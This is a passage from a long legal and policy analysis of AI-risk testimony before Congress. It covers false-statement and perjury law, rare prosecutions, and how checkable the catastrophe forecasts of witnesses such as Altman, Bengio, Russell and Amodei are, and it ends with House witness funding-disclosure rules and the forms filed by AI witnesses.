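The argument for including them begins with the ordinary meaning of "review". A committee that calls experts to help it decide whether the country needs an AI law is reviewing the subject. House Rule X uses the word this way when it tells most standing committees to "review and study" conditions that may call for new legislation, whether or not anyone has introduced a bill. Even "investigation" can be broad enough to cover them. In a 1957 case that Shampansky quotes, the Supreme Court said Congress's power to investigate extends to inquiries about "proposed or possibly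 needed statutes".

The drafting history also gives this reading some support. The bill before Congress in July 1996 would have covered only people who supplied information to "a duly authorized investigation". The final Act has "investigation or review", and the added words ought to have some effect.

On the other side, the Justice Department summarized the finished law as reaching "congressional investigations" and did not mention reviews. If Congress wanted to exempt its legislative function, it would be strange for the exemption not to cover a hearing on a possible bill, the most typical legislative event. "Review" might mean something closer to an audit, such as the examinations of federal programmes by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

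The broader reading seems better, at least for a formal hearing with an announced subject. The limit would still exclude letters, lobbying meetings and prank notes like the one in *Pickett*. But a defence lawyer would have a reasonable argument against this reading, and under *Pickett* the prosecution would have to persuade the jury as well as the judge on this point.

The oath matters more legally at legislative hearings than at investigative ones. In an investigation, section 1001 already covers the witness, and the oath adds a possible perjury charge with the same maximum sentence. At a legislative hearing, perjury may be the only charge that avoids the dispute over "investigation or review". The six AI witnesses who took an oath before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 therefore had a clearer legal duty not to lie than witnesses who made similar claims to other committees without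 an oath.

### Written statements and later answers

Section 1001 covers false documents as well as false speech. If a hearing counts as an investigation or review, a witness's written statement and answers to questions for the record should fall under the statute too. Under *Pickett*, a prosecutor would have to show that the review was still going on when the answers arrived. An open hearing record would be good evidence of that.

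Written statements might also come under the other part of section 1001(c), which covers administrative matters, including "a document required by law, rule, or regulation to be submitted to the Congress". Senate rules require most witnesses to file a written statement. But the listed documents are examples of administrative matters, and a statement on the danger of human extinction isn't administrative in any normal sense. The financial disclosures that House witnesses file fit much better, because prosecutors already use this provision against false statements on similar forms. Answers to questions for the record fit worse, because they respond to individual members rather than to a rule of the chamber.

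Perjury is less likely to apply to any of these papers, because the usual oath concerns the testimony the witness is about to give, not papers filed before or after the hearing. Section 1621 does cover documents signed under penalty of perjury, though, so a committee that wanted more certainty could ask witnesses to sign their statements and written answers that way. The request would take one sentence and would cover the long technical documents that contain most of the checkable claims.

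### How often anyone is prosecuted

Convictions for lying to Congress are very rare. P. J. Meitl's 2007 article *The Perjury Paradox*, the usual source on this point, counted only six people convicted of perjury or related charges for lying to Congress since the 1940s. The figure is approximate because the total depends on what one counts.

Any list of people convicted of lying to Congress should include John Mitchell and H. R. Haldeman, senior figures in the Nixon administration whom a jury convicted of crimes including perjury before the Senate's Watergate committee. John Poindexter, a national security adviser under Ronald Reagan, is a less clear case. A jury convicted him in 1990 of offences that included false statements to Congress, and an appeals court overturned the convictions the following year. But even if the true number were two or three times Meitl's count, it would be tiny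 compared with the thousands of people who testify in each two-year Congress.

Prosecutors have brought a few cases since. The baseball pitcher Roger Clemens went on trial for denying to a House committee and its staff that he had used performance-enhancing drugs, and in 2012 a jury acquitted him on every count. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 under section 1001 to lying about a plan to build a Trump Tower in Moscow. He lied in a written statement to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which confirms that a lie on paper can be enough. In 2019 a jury convicted Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Trump, of lying to the House Intelligence Committee, obstructing its investigation and tampering with a witness. Trump commuted his 40-month prison sentence and later pardoned him.

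All of these defendants were answering questions about their own past conduct or that of people close to them, and none was an independent expert invited to discuss policy. A special counsel also investigated Cohen and Stone, and had the staff and legal powers to obtain emails and compare them with the testimony. Committees rarely have similar means of checking testimony against an AI company's internal tests.

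The small number of convictions doesn't measure how often witnesses lie. Some lies go unnoticed, and others are too hard to prove because the witness can claim to have misremembered. Congress also cannot bring criminal charges itself, though it can refer a witness to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch and can decline to act. An administration has little reason to prosecute its own officials for false testimony that it wanted Congress to hear.

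### The Comey case and others in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has recently shown more interest in using these laws, but mainly against people President Trump regards as enemies. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted James Comey, the former FBI director whom Trump dismissed in 2017. It accused him of lying to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2020 about authorizing leaks to the press. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so the indictment came days before the deadline.

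A judge dismissed the case two months later for a reason unrelated to the testimony. The prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, had no lawful appointment and had secured the indictment by herself, according to *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump* (Goudsward, 2026). She had been Trump's personal lawyer and had never worked as a prosecutor before. Trump had demanded action against Comey in a social media post shortly before the charge. Comey argued that the prosecution was vindictive, but the judge dismissed the case without ruling on this.

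The Justice Department appealed, and three judges heard arguments on September 15, 2026. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, two of them appeared to agree that the improper appointment was fatal to the indictments. The court seems not to have ruled by early November. Comey also faces charges over a social media post that allegedly threatened Trump and over an alleged leak of defence information, which Deese (2026) reported in October in *James Comey charged in national defense information leak case*. Neither case concerns testimony to Congress.

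Unsworn testimony can lead to charges of lying to Congress. In October 2026 the department charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with one count each, according to CBS News' *2 ex-FBI officials charged with lying to Congress about Hunter Biden laptop*. Prosecutors said that in 2023 the two had played down what they knew about investigations of President Joe Biden's son when they testified to the House Judiciary Committee. The criminal complaint described their testimony as sworn, but neither had been under oath.

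A magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, dismissed the complaint on November 2, the day before the midterm elections. According to the Associated Press' *Judge cites 'weaponization' in tossing charges for ex-FBI agents accused of lying* (2026), Faruqui listed the mistake about the oath among several errors, but the more serious problem was that prosecutors had not shown that the statements were intentionally false, that they had affected the committee's investigation or that the officials had any motive to deceive. (The requirement of an actual effect, as reported, is stricter than the usual test, under which a lie need only be capable of having one.) An FBI agent on the case had testified that colleagues saw it as something of a "witch hunt". The department can still ask a grand jury for an indictment.

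Committees can also be partisan about criminal referrals. In July 2026, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, issued a criminal referral against Jack Smith, the special counsel who had brought two criminal cases against Trump (ABC News, *House Judiciary Committee Chairman Jim Jordan issues criminal referral against former special*, 2026).

### Deterrence and selective prosecution

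Prosecuting more people who lie to Congress would in principle make testimony more reliable. Because the law is almost never enforced, it deters only cautious people, who would probably tell the truth anyway. Executives of AI companies look like a good place to start, since the lack of a motive, which troubled Faruqui, would seldom be a problem in cases against them.

The Justice Department would choose the defendants, and its record in 2025 and 2026 gives reason to doubt that it would choose fairly. If prosecutions depend on who has annoyed the president, the law no longer rewards honesty. An executive on good terms with the administration could shade the truth with little risk of prosecution, while a researcher who criticized its AI policy might worry about being prosecuted for an honest mistake. Judges stopped the cases against Comey and the two FBI officials, but only after the defendants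 had been publicly accused of crimes and had needed to pay for lawyers.

Even if the law were enforced fairly, a greater threat of prosecution would probably produce fewer outright lies but more narrowly true answers, such as one that covers only the model released in March. Companies already have lawyers to prepare their witnesses, and after *Bronston* such answers are the safe course.

It would be reasonable to reserve these laws for cases where documents contradict a witness on a specific fact, such as whether a company ran a test or what its model scored. Requiring a committee's senior members from both parties to agree before it refers a witness for prosecution would filter out some partisan cases, though the Justice Department could still act on its own. Committees can also request the documents at the time of the hearing, which is cheaper than a trial and doesn't require proving what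 the witness was thinking.

For now, a reader of AI testimony should give the threat of prosecution only a little weight. It gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove a plainly false number from a chief executive's statement, but it does much less to deter a true but misleading number and nothing to deter a guess the witness honestly believes.

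## Forecasts of catastrophe as testimony

A witness who tells Congress that AI may kill millions of people is nearly always making a forecast, and the rules on truthful testimony hardly restrict forecasts. The criminal laws punish only knowing falsehoods, and neither chamber requires witnesses to have evidence for their predictions, so a witness can sincerely predict a catastrophe under oath without any evidence for it.

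This argument holds for most testimony about AI risk, but a forecast can still be a lie if the witness does not believe it or includes a false statement of fact in it.

### How a forecast can be a lie

Suppose a chief executive testifies, "I expect AI to design a new pathogen by 2030." This makes a claim about the future, which nobody can check yet, and a claim about what the executive expects now, which is already true or false. If the executive told the company's board last week that there was no realistic chance of this before 2045, the testimony is a lie, even if the pathogen appears in 2029. The perjury statute fits this case because it covers any material statement that the witness "does not believe to be true". It also applies to an executive who is privately alarmed but tells the committee not to worry.

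Proving that a witness lied about a forecast requires evidence of what the witness really thought. AI companies have to plan their spending years ahead, so their executives often have internal forecasts and board papers on record. A professor with no budget to plan may have no such records.

Vague wording makes proof even harder. A witness who says that AI "could" cause a disaster has expressed a belief that the disaster is possible. Someone who puts the chance at one in two and someone who puts it at one in a million could both hold that belief, so hardly any private email could contradict it.

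### Opinions in securities law

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when an opinion can be false. The case concerned a securities law that lets investors sue if the document a company files before selling shares misstates an important fact or omits one that investors need to avoid being misled. The case is useful here only as an analogy, since it did not involve congressional testimony.

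Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in a filing that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong.

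Kagan added that every opinion asserts at least one fact, which is that the speaker holds it. Some opinions also assert other facts. Her example was a company that says it believes its televisions have the highest resolution on the market because it uses a patented technology its rivals can't get. If there is no such technology, the company has misstated a fact, even if it sincerely believes its televisions have the highest resolution.

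An opinion can also mislead people about how the speaker arrived at it. Investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful may reasonably assume that it asked a lawyer. If it didn't, and doesn't say so, it may be liable. A company can protect itself by giving the basis for its opinion or by saying how tentative it is. It doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way, because investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence.

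Applied to AI, the reasoning in *Omnicare* would cover an executive who predicts disaster "because of what our tests found" when the company ran no tests. The laws on lying to Congress would probably cover that too, since it is a false statement about the past. But if the head of an AI company says only, "I believe these models will be dangerous by 2026," listeners would naturally assume that the executive had looked at the company's internal evidence. If the executive had not, *Omnicare* suggests that the statement is misleading.

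A forecast to Congress that misleads by omission probably still isn't a crime. The securities law in *Omnicare* expressly covers misleading omissions, and investors need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. But the laws on lying to Congress seldom cover a true statement that misleads by leaving something out. The omissions rule is therefore the part of *Omnicare* that applies least to testimony, even though it would do the most to make forecasters show their evidence.

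### Altman's plans and Altman's fears

Sam Altman's sworn testimony in May 2023 combined a warning that nobody could check with a statement the committee could have checked immediately. When Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause AI development for six months, Altman replied, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that OpenAI was "not currently training what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months.

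The first half of that answer was already true or false when he gave it. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the company would have had records, and the committee could have asked for them that afternoon. The wording was a little ambiguous, because OpenAI decides which model to call GPT-5. The second half stated an intention he reported as current, which internal plans could have confirmed or contradicted.

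Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. When Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Blumenthal let Altman answer again. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong".

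OpenAI's files could show Altman's statement to be false only by showing that he didn't believe it. He gave no date, mechanism or amount of harm, and "can" is compatible with almost any probability. Under oath he committed to much less than he had in the sentence Blumenthal read out, which at least included "probably" and specified the outcome.

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity about these fears. He said it was "very apparent physically" and that he was sitting closer to Altman than he ever had, with one exception. This deserves some weight because Marcus had spent much of the morning criticizing OpenAI. But people are poor judges of sincerity. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments with more than 24,000 participants and found that participants told truths from lies 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from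 guessing.

Even if the senators had known for certain that Altman was sincere, they would have learned only what he feared, not how likely it was to happen.

Sincere witnesses can also contradict each other. In May, Marcus said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, was not close, and gave a rough estimate of 50 years. Ten weeks later, Yoshua Bengio told the same subcommittee that human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. Both men were under oath and presumably sincere, so the oath did not help the senators choose between their forecasts.

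### What Bengio and Russell predicted

Bengio (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he used to think AI comparable to humans at most cognitive tasks was between a few decades and a century away, but now put it at a few years to a couple of decades. He changed his mind mainly because language models had improved far more than he expected when companies gave an existing method more data and computing power. He thought the models still lacked some aspects of reasoning, but his own research suggested that a breakthrough there could be near.

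This reasoning is easy to follow and gives the forecast some support, but it doesn't explain why the range should be a few years to 20 rather than, say, 10 to 40. The range is also so wide that nobody could call it wrong before the 2040s. Bengio worried most about the early end, especially anything within five years, because he expected governments to need longer than that to prepare. He called the chance that superhuman AI was only a few years away "significant" but didn't give a number.

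At the hearing, Blumenthal said he thought all the witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and that it could also take a couple of decades. No rule required him to make this useful correction.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July record, Bengio referred in the same answer to "my calculations" and said that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He didn't give the starting probability. Reducing it from 20% to 0.2% would justify an enormous effort, but the same hundredfold cut would matter far less if the probability started at one in 100,000.

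Bengio's phrase "my calculations" puts a factual claim inside an opinion, because it implies that calculations exist. His written statement contains none, and Blumenthal moved on without asking for them. Bengio may well have been speaking loosely, but a later reader can't tell whether the factor of 100 came from a model or from a general impression.

Nine days later he gave a narrower forecast to a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, estimated that direct threats to democracy and national security from the misuse of AI would arrive in one to three years. That period ended in August 2026, but checking the forecast still requires deciding what counts as a direct threat.

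Stuart Russell was more reluctant to name a date. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he warned that AGI could bring risks up to human extinction, but thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He said AI systems still needed a consistent internal model of the world, a way to accumulate knowledge, and the ability to plan over long periods. He considered it very difficult to predict when anyone would develop these. He did pass on other people's estimates, including one of 5 to 20 years from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

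Russell also told a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about this the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can dismiss something as impossible a day before someone else sees how it might be done. But one story can't establish how often this happens, and one could tell just as many about technologies that experts promised and nobody delivered. Russell used it to argue for preparing early, which is sensible under uncertainty and doesn't require predicting when a technology will arrive.

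### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Dario Amodei made the most specific catastrophic-risk claim at either hearing. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep everyone safe. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply that expertise. They found that current systems could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

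He then said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would supply "all the missing pieces" and make many more people capable of a large-scale attack.

His wording varied during the hearing. He left the condition about guardrails out of his spoken summary. He told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which sounds stronger than saying there is a substantial risk. Later he told Hawley to focus on 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and restored the condition by saying that things would go badly without restraints on AI systems. The written version, which gives a window from July 2025 to July 2026, is the fairest one to judge him by.

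Amodei offered two kinds of support, the study and the extrapolation. He described the study's findings only at "a very coarse level of detail", so readers of his statement can't tell which models the experts tested, how many steps they tried, how often the models got them right, or how well people did on the same steps with an ordinary search engine. He added that US officials who had received briefings all found the results disquieting. Their reactions support the findings only if the officials knew enough to spot a weak study.

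He had a good reason for saying so little. A list of the steps that terrorists find hardest, with notes on which ones a chatbot can explain, would help them. He offered any interested senator a more detailed private briefing. This was reasonable, but it doesn't help people who have only the hearing record. He could probably have published some safer facts, such as the number of experts and the overall success rate.

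The extrapolation is easier to examine because he gave figures. He suggested measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training methods. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying these rates gives annual growth of about 5.7 times using his lowest figures and 20 times using his highest. Over two to three years, total growth would be between 32 and 8,000 times.

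Outsiders could compare these rates with public data on chips and training. Amodei also had a track record, since he was one of the researchers who first documented this steady improvement, in 2018, and it had continued. The weak point is the final inference, because the statement does not show whether a 32-fold or 8,000-fold increase in power would enable a model to fill in a missing step in a laboratory procedure. A hundredfold increase might be enough, or some steps might depend on manual skill that text cannot supply.

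Russell's written statement was a better source of public evidence on the same danger. He quoted a publicly available paper about an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four possible pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The experiment shows that chatbots would provide alarming information, but the passage Russell quoted doesn't report how much of it the students could have found without a chatbot, or whether they could have used it.

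### Later evidence on the biological forecast

Amodei's window has now closed, so we can check how the forecast did. The best direct test came right at the start of the window. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to have access to AI models or only to the internet.

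AI made no statistically significant difference. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, or roughly four people against five. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

This counts against the early end of the forecast. If the models of mid-2025 could have filled in every missing piece for a beginner, far more than four people should have finished. Most of the novices failed even with a chatbot, which suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier.

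The trial does not refute the forecast, though. It ended about a year before the forecast period did, and AI improved a great deal in that year. It tested novices, while Amodei was worried about a wider range of people, some of whom might already have laboratory training. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. And "a substantial risk" might mean one chance in four, in which case the outcome would usually not happen.

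Evidence from the other end of the forecast period supports the opposite conclusion. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), a safety report Anthropic released with the model, treated it as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher one concerns new kinds. Anthropic had already taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

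A little over three years after the hearing, Anthropic was treating one of its own models as roughly the kind of system it had warned about. This gives the forecast limited support, because a careful company will apply safeguards before it is sure a model has reached the threshold for them. The card doesn't show that any beginner has made a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic was also in effect judging its own forecast, although it had some incentive to conclude that the forecast was wrong, because the safeguards cost money and annoy customers.

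The absence of such an attack also does not show that the forecast failed. Amodei predicted a capability, and only if nobody introduced suitable guardrails. Anthropic and other companies did introduce some. No attack would be expected if those guardrails worked, or if the danger was never real.

The warning therefore looks broadly right about the direction of events, but its timing may be too early. "Substantial risk" and "all the missing pieces" are too imprecise for anyone to judge it much more definitely.

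### In defence of forecasts without proof

It can be unfair to fault these witnesses for lacking proof. Congress can't wait for a catastrophe to confirm their forecasts, and laws take years to write and put into effect. Bengio argued that governments must act before a crisis, and compared the situation to COVID, which caught most of them unprepared. If a committee waited for a trial showing that beginners could build weapons with AI, the models might already be on sale, and developers couldn't recall any they had released for anyone to download.

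Expert judgment is also a kind of evidence. People who build AI systems notice things they can't easily quantify, much as an experienced doctor may suspect an illness before the test results arrive. Bengio's change of mind is some evidence because it was uncomfortable for someone who had spent his career advancing the technology. A committee that ignored all such judgment would have little other evidence to consider.

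Both points are good reasons to hear forecasts, but not to accept vague ones, because the argument for acting early depends on the probabilities. Suppose a $1 billion programme reduces the risk of an attack that would kill a million people. If it cuts the risk by one percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, which is a good use of the money. If it cuts the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, it saves 10 lives on average, at $100 million each, and the money would almost certainly do more good elsewhere. A senator who hears only that the risk is "substantial" can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

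Expert judgment also tends to be best where experts quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. AI researchers get fairly regular feedback about how fast models improve, which is a reason to take Amodei's views on that seriously. They get almost none about how often a more capable model leads to mass death. The committee should therefore give much more weight to an expert's forecast of what AI will be able to do than to the same expert's forecast of what people will do with it.

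### Turning a warning into a forecast

A forecast that others can check needs an outcome, a date and a probability. None of the four best-known warnings from the 2023 hearings had all three:

| Witness | Outcome | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | "Significant harm to the world" | None | None |
| Amodei | AI can supply all the missing knowledge for a biological weapon, without guardrails | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" |
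| Bengio | AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | None for the whole range |
| Russell | AGI causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction | None | None |

Amodei's warning comes closest, so it is the easiest to repair. He could have said something like this, although the numbers here are invented and he might have chosen very different ones:

"I think there is a 30% chance that by July 25, 2026, an AI model with its safeguards removed will enable at least half of a group of biology graduates to complete a harmless laboratory version of the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. I expect fewer than one in ten to succeed with the internet alone."

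This version specifies who must succeed, at what and how often. Because the tasks are harmless, researchers can run the test without making anything dangerous. Removing the safeguards addresses the condition about guardrails, so good safety work by AI companies can't make the forecast look wrong. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have been close to a first attempt at this test, and repeating it with graduates and the models of July 2026 could have settled the matter.

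Others could then score the forecast. One common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, so lower scores are better. A witness who said 30% would score 0.09 if the event didn't happen and 0.49 if it did. One who said 90% would score 0.81 or 0.01. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a good forecaster can be unlucky, but a witness who gave a committee ten such forecasts about the next few years would soon have a record. The forecasts could cover developments that would have to come before human extinction, since nobody can build a record on extinction itself.

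Some witnesses will dislike giving numerical forecasts because other people can use them to show that they were wrong. A better objection is that a number can make a guess sound like a measurement. If a witness has no more reason to say 30% than 3%, "I don't know" is the more honest answer. Even a precise forecast is unsupported until the witness explains where the number came from.

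## What House witnesses must disclose about money

When nobody can check a witness's forecast, Congress has reason to ask what the witness gains if it is believed. The House requires witnesses from outside government to list certain government money and certain roles in organizations, which shows a small part of what they might gain. This requirement is usually called the truth-in-testimony rule, a misleading name because it does not test whether testimony is true. It covers only a few kinds of interest and leaves out much of the money behind testimony on AI risk.

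### What the rule requires

The disclosure rule is clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI. In the version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) printed for the 119th Congress (2025–26), it applies to any witness "appearing in a non-governmental capacity", which includes professors, executives and campaigners but not federal, state or local officials speaking for their governments. The rule does not apply at the Appropriations Committee's general hearings on the budget.

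Each of these witnesses must attach a curriculum vitae and a disclosure of government money to the written statement. The disclosure covers federal grants and contracts, and contracts, grants or payments "originating with a foreign government". The witness has to list the money only if:

- it arrived in the past 36 months,
- it went to the witness or to an entity the witness represents, and
- it is "related to the subject matter of the hearing".

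House witnesses must disclose the amount and source of federal money, including subgrants and subcontracts, and the amount and country of origin of foreign money.

Witnesses must also disclose whether they are fiduciaries of any organization with an interest in the subject of the hearing. In ordinary law, a fiduciary is someone with a duty to act in another's interest, such as a trustee. The House uses the word more broadly, to include directors, officers, advisors and resident agents (people who accept legal papers for a company). Witnesses don't have to say how much the role pays.

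Committees must post all this online by the same deadlines as the rest of the written statement, with redactions for privacy or security.

What a witness must disclose depends heavily on the word "related", which the rule doesn't define. Suppose a professor has a $3 million federal grant for research on computer vision and testifies about AI and biological weapons. The grant is related if the subject of the hearing is AI, but probably not if the subject is biological weapons. Because the professor fills in the form, in practice the professor decides whether the grant is related.

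### How the rule grew

The annotated rules of the U.S. House of Representatives record four main changes:

| Year | What the House changed |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Encouraged committees to obtain curricula vitae and disclosures of certain interests from nongovernmental witnesses |
| 2011 | Required committees to put the disclosures online, and allowed redactions for privacy |
| 2015 | Added contracts and payments from foreign governments, limited the disclosures to the subject of the hearing, and allowed redactions for security |
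| 2021 | Added fiduciary roles and foreign grants, set the 36-month window, and told committees to publish 24 hours ahead |

Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, proposed the 2015 change after a 2014 *New York Times* investigation into foreign governments' donations to Washington think tanks. According to *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the House adopted weaker wording than Speier intended, limiting disclosure to money related to the hearing. The annotated rules show that this limit was also new in 2015, so the same amendment that added foreign governments to the rule gave witnesses a reason to leave some funding undisclosed.

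In 2021, the disclosure window became three years for every witness, an increase of less than a year. Witnesses previously had to cover the current calendar year and the two before it, which came to almost three years for someone testifying in late December but only a little over two for someone testifying in early January.

The House has not changed the clause since, but committees can ask for more. The Foreign Affairs Committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), require witnesses to disclose whether they are negotiating or awaiting approval for a contract, grant or payment from a foreign government. This requirement isn't limited to the subject of the hearing, but it covers only witnesses, not their employers. The committee also asks whether the witness has an active registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political or publicity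 work for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Natural Resources Committee also asks about current or pending litigation involving the federal government.

The Senate has no similar rule requiring witnesses to disclose who funds them, and POGO recommended that it adopt one. A Senate committee could add the requirement to its own rules or invitations. The AI witnesses of 2023 whose warnings became best known, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, testified to the Senate, so the House rule didn't apply to them.

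### Almost no penalty

A House member who thinks the chamber is breaking its own rules can usually raise a point of order, a formal objection on which the presiding officer rules. This is very hard to do over a defective hearing, because only a member of the committee that sent the bill to the House can object, and only if someone raised the problem in time in committee and the committee mishandled it. If the objection succeeds, the bill may go back to committee.

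None of this affects the witness who left something out. It also requires a bill, and many hearings on AI never lead to one. Knowingly submitting a false form could be a crime, but a witness who omits a grant because they honestly decided it was unrelated has not lied.

POGO reviewed the publicly available forms of nongovernmental witnesses who testified before three House committees from 2016 to 2018. At Foreign Affairs, about 10% of these witnesses had not filed a form. At Appropriations, 26% had not, and only three of the seven witnesses who reported foreign money gave details. At Armed Services, about 77% had no form online. That committee told POGO it had received some forms but had not posted them, and it posted at least three after POGO asked.

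These figures are old, and the committees deal mostly with defence, foreign policy and spending, so they may be a poor guide to AI witnesses today. POGO also disclosed that one of its staff had worked on the proposed rule for Speier. But the counts are simple, and anybody with the same forms could repeat them.

There were also problems with the forms that witnesses did file. None of the forms from Atlantic Council witnesses listed any related foreign money. Yet the think tank's annual report named more than a dozen foreign governments or government-owned companies as donors of at least $25,000 a year, and the United Arab Emirates alone had given at least $1 million in 2017. Witnesses from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, testified to the Foreign Affairs Committee 21 times. They reported related foreign money in six cases and none in 14, and one form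 was missing. The think tanks told POGO that donors do not control their work, which may well be true, but the rule was meant to let members judge this for themselves.

### Speaking only for oneself

A witness can also avoid disclosing an employer's money by testifying as an individual, because the rule covers that money only if the employer is "an entity represented by the witness". A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told POGO that whether a witness must disclose this money depends on the invitation. If the committee invites an expert as an individual, the expert doesn't have to disclose the employer's funding.

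Witnesses from the Brookings Institution stated that their views were their own and linked to lists of Brookings donors. In six of seven cases, they also answered "yes" to the question about foreign money in case some of it was relevant. The Atlantic Council's Naz Durakoglu testified in 2017 about democracy in Turkey and later tried to amend her disclosure form to add Turkish funding for one of the council's conferences. Subcommittee staff considered the correction unnecessary, and impossible because the form was already in the record.

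There is a decent argument for this exception. A university may have thousands of grants, and a professor who speaks for herself may know nothing about most of them, so it would make little sense to have her list a grant to the dental school. But committees invite people partly because of where they work, and chairs normally introduce them by their job titles, so the witness benefits from the employer's reputation without having to disclose its funding.

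### What AI witnesses have filed

The forms filed at recent House hearings on AI contain little about money, and apparently for reasons the rule allows.

On December 17, 2025, two House Homeland Security subcommittees heard from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had recently reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to automate much of a spying campaign. On his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), Graham listed Anthropic as the organization he represented and answered "N/A" to the fiduciary question. He reported no related federal grants or contracts and no related foreign government money.

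He also described two unpaid agreements under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test Anthropic's models before release. The rule didn't require him to disclose these, since no money changed hands. They may still be the most useful thing on the form, because they give members the names of two public bodies that might be able to confirm or dispute what Anthropic says about its models.

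Graham defined the subject of his testimony as AI-enabled cyber threats and the Chinese campaign. The hearing was broader, and its title covered quantum computing, AI, cloud computing and the future of cybersecurity. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) first invited Amodei, it said it was examining how these technologies were changing defence and the methods of state-sponsored hackers.

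In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million over two years, to develop AI for national security. Graham could reasonably leave it out under his definition of the subject. It was also an "other transaction", which federal law treats separately from ordinary contracts and grants. Under a broader definition, a member might have wanted to know about it. The agreement was public, but a member who relied on the form would have missed it.

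A university witness had even less to report. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University centre, testified to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee in June 2025. In his disclosure form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025), he gave the entity he represented as "self" and answered "N/A" on grants and foreign money. Vanderbilt receives a great deal of federal research money, but he did not have to report any of it because he was representing himself. Members could still see where he worked because he used his university title in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2025).

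The form he signed covered money received since January 1, 2020, almost five and a half years before the hearing. The House rule covers only the previous three years. That start date would have been correct for a hearing at the beginning of 2023, so the committee may just not have updated its form.

Business witnesses can also appear for themselves. In his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* for a September 2025 hearing on AI in finance, Gorfine (2025) gave his position as chief executive but appears to have ticked "Self." Miller (2025) represented Tracklight, a company she co-founded, at a June 2025 hearing on AI in government. In her *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, she also seems to have listed fiduciary roles at two other organizations, Program Integrity Alliance and Audient Group. The rule worked as intended here, since a member could ask her about them. But the form doesn't show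 what she did for either organization or what it stood to gain.

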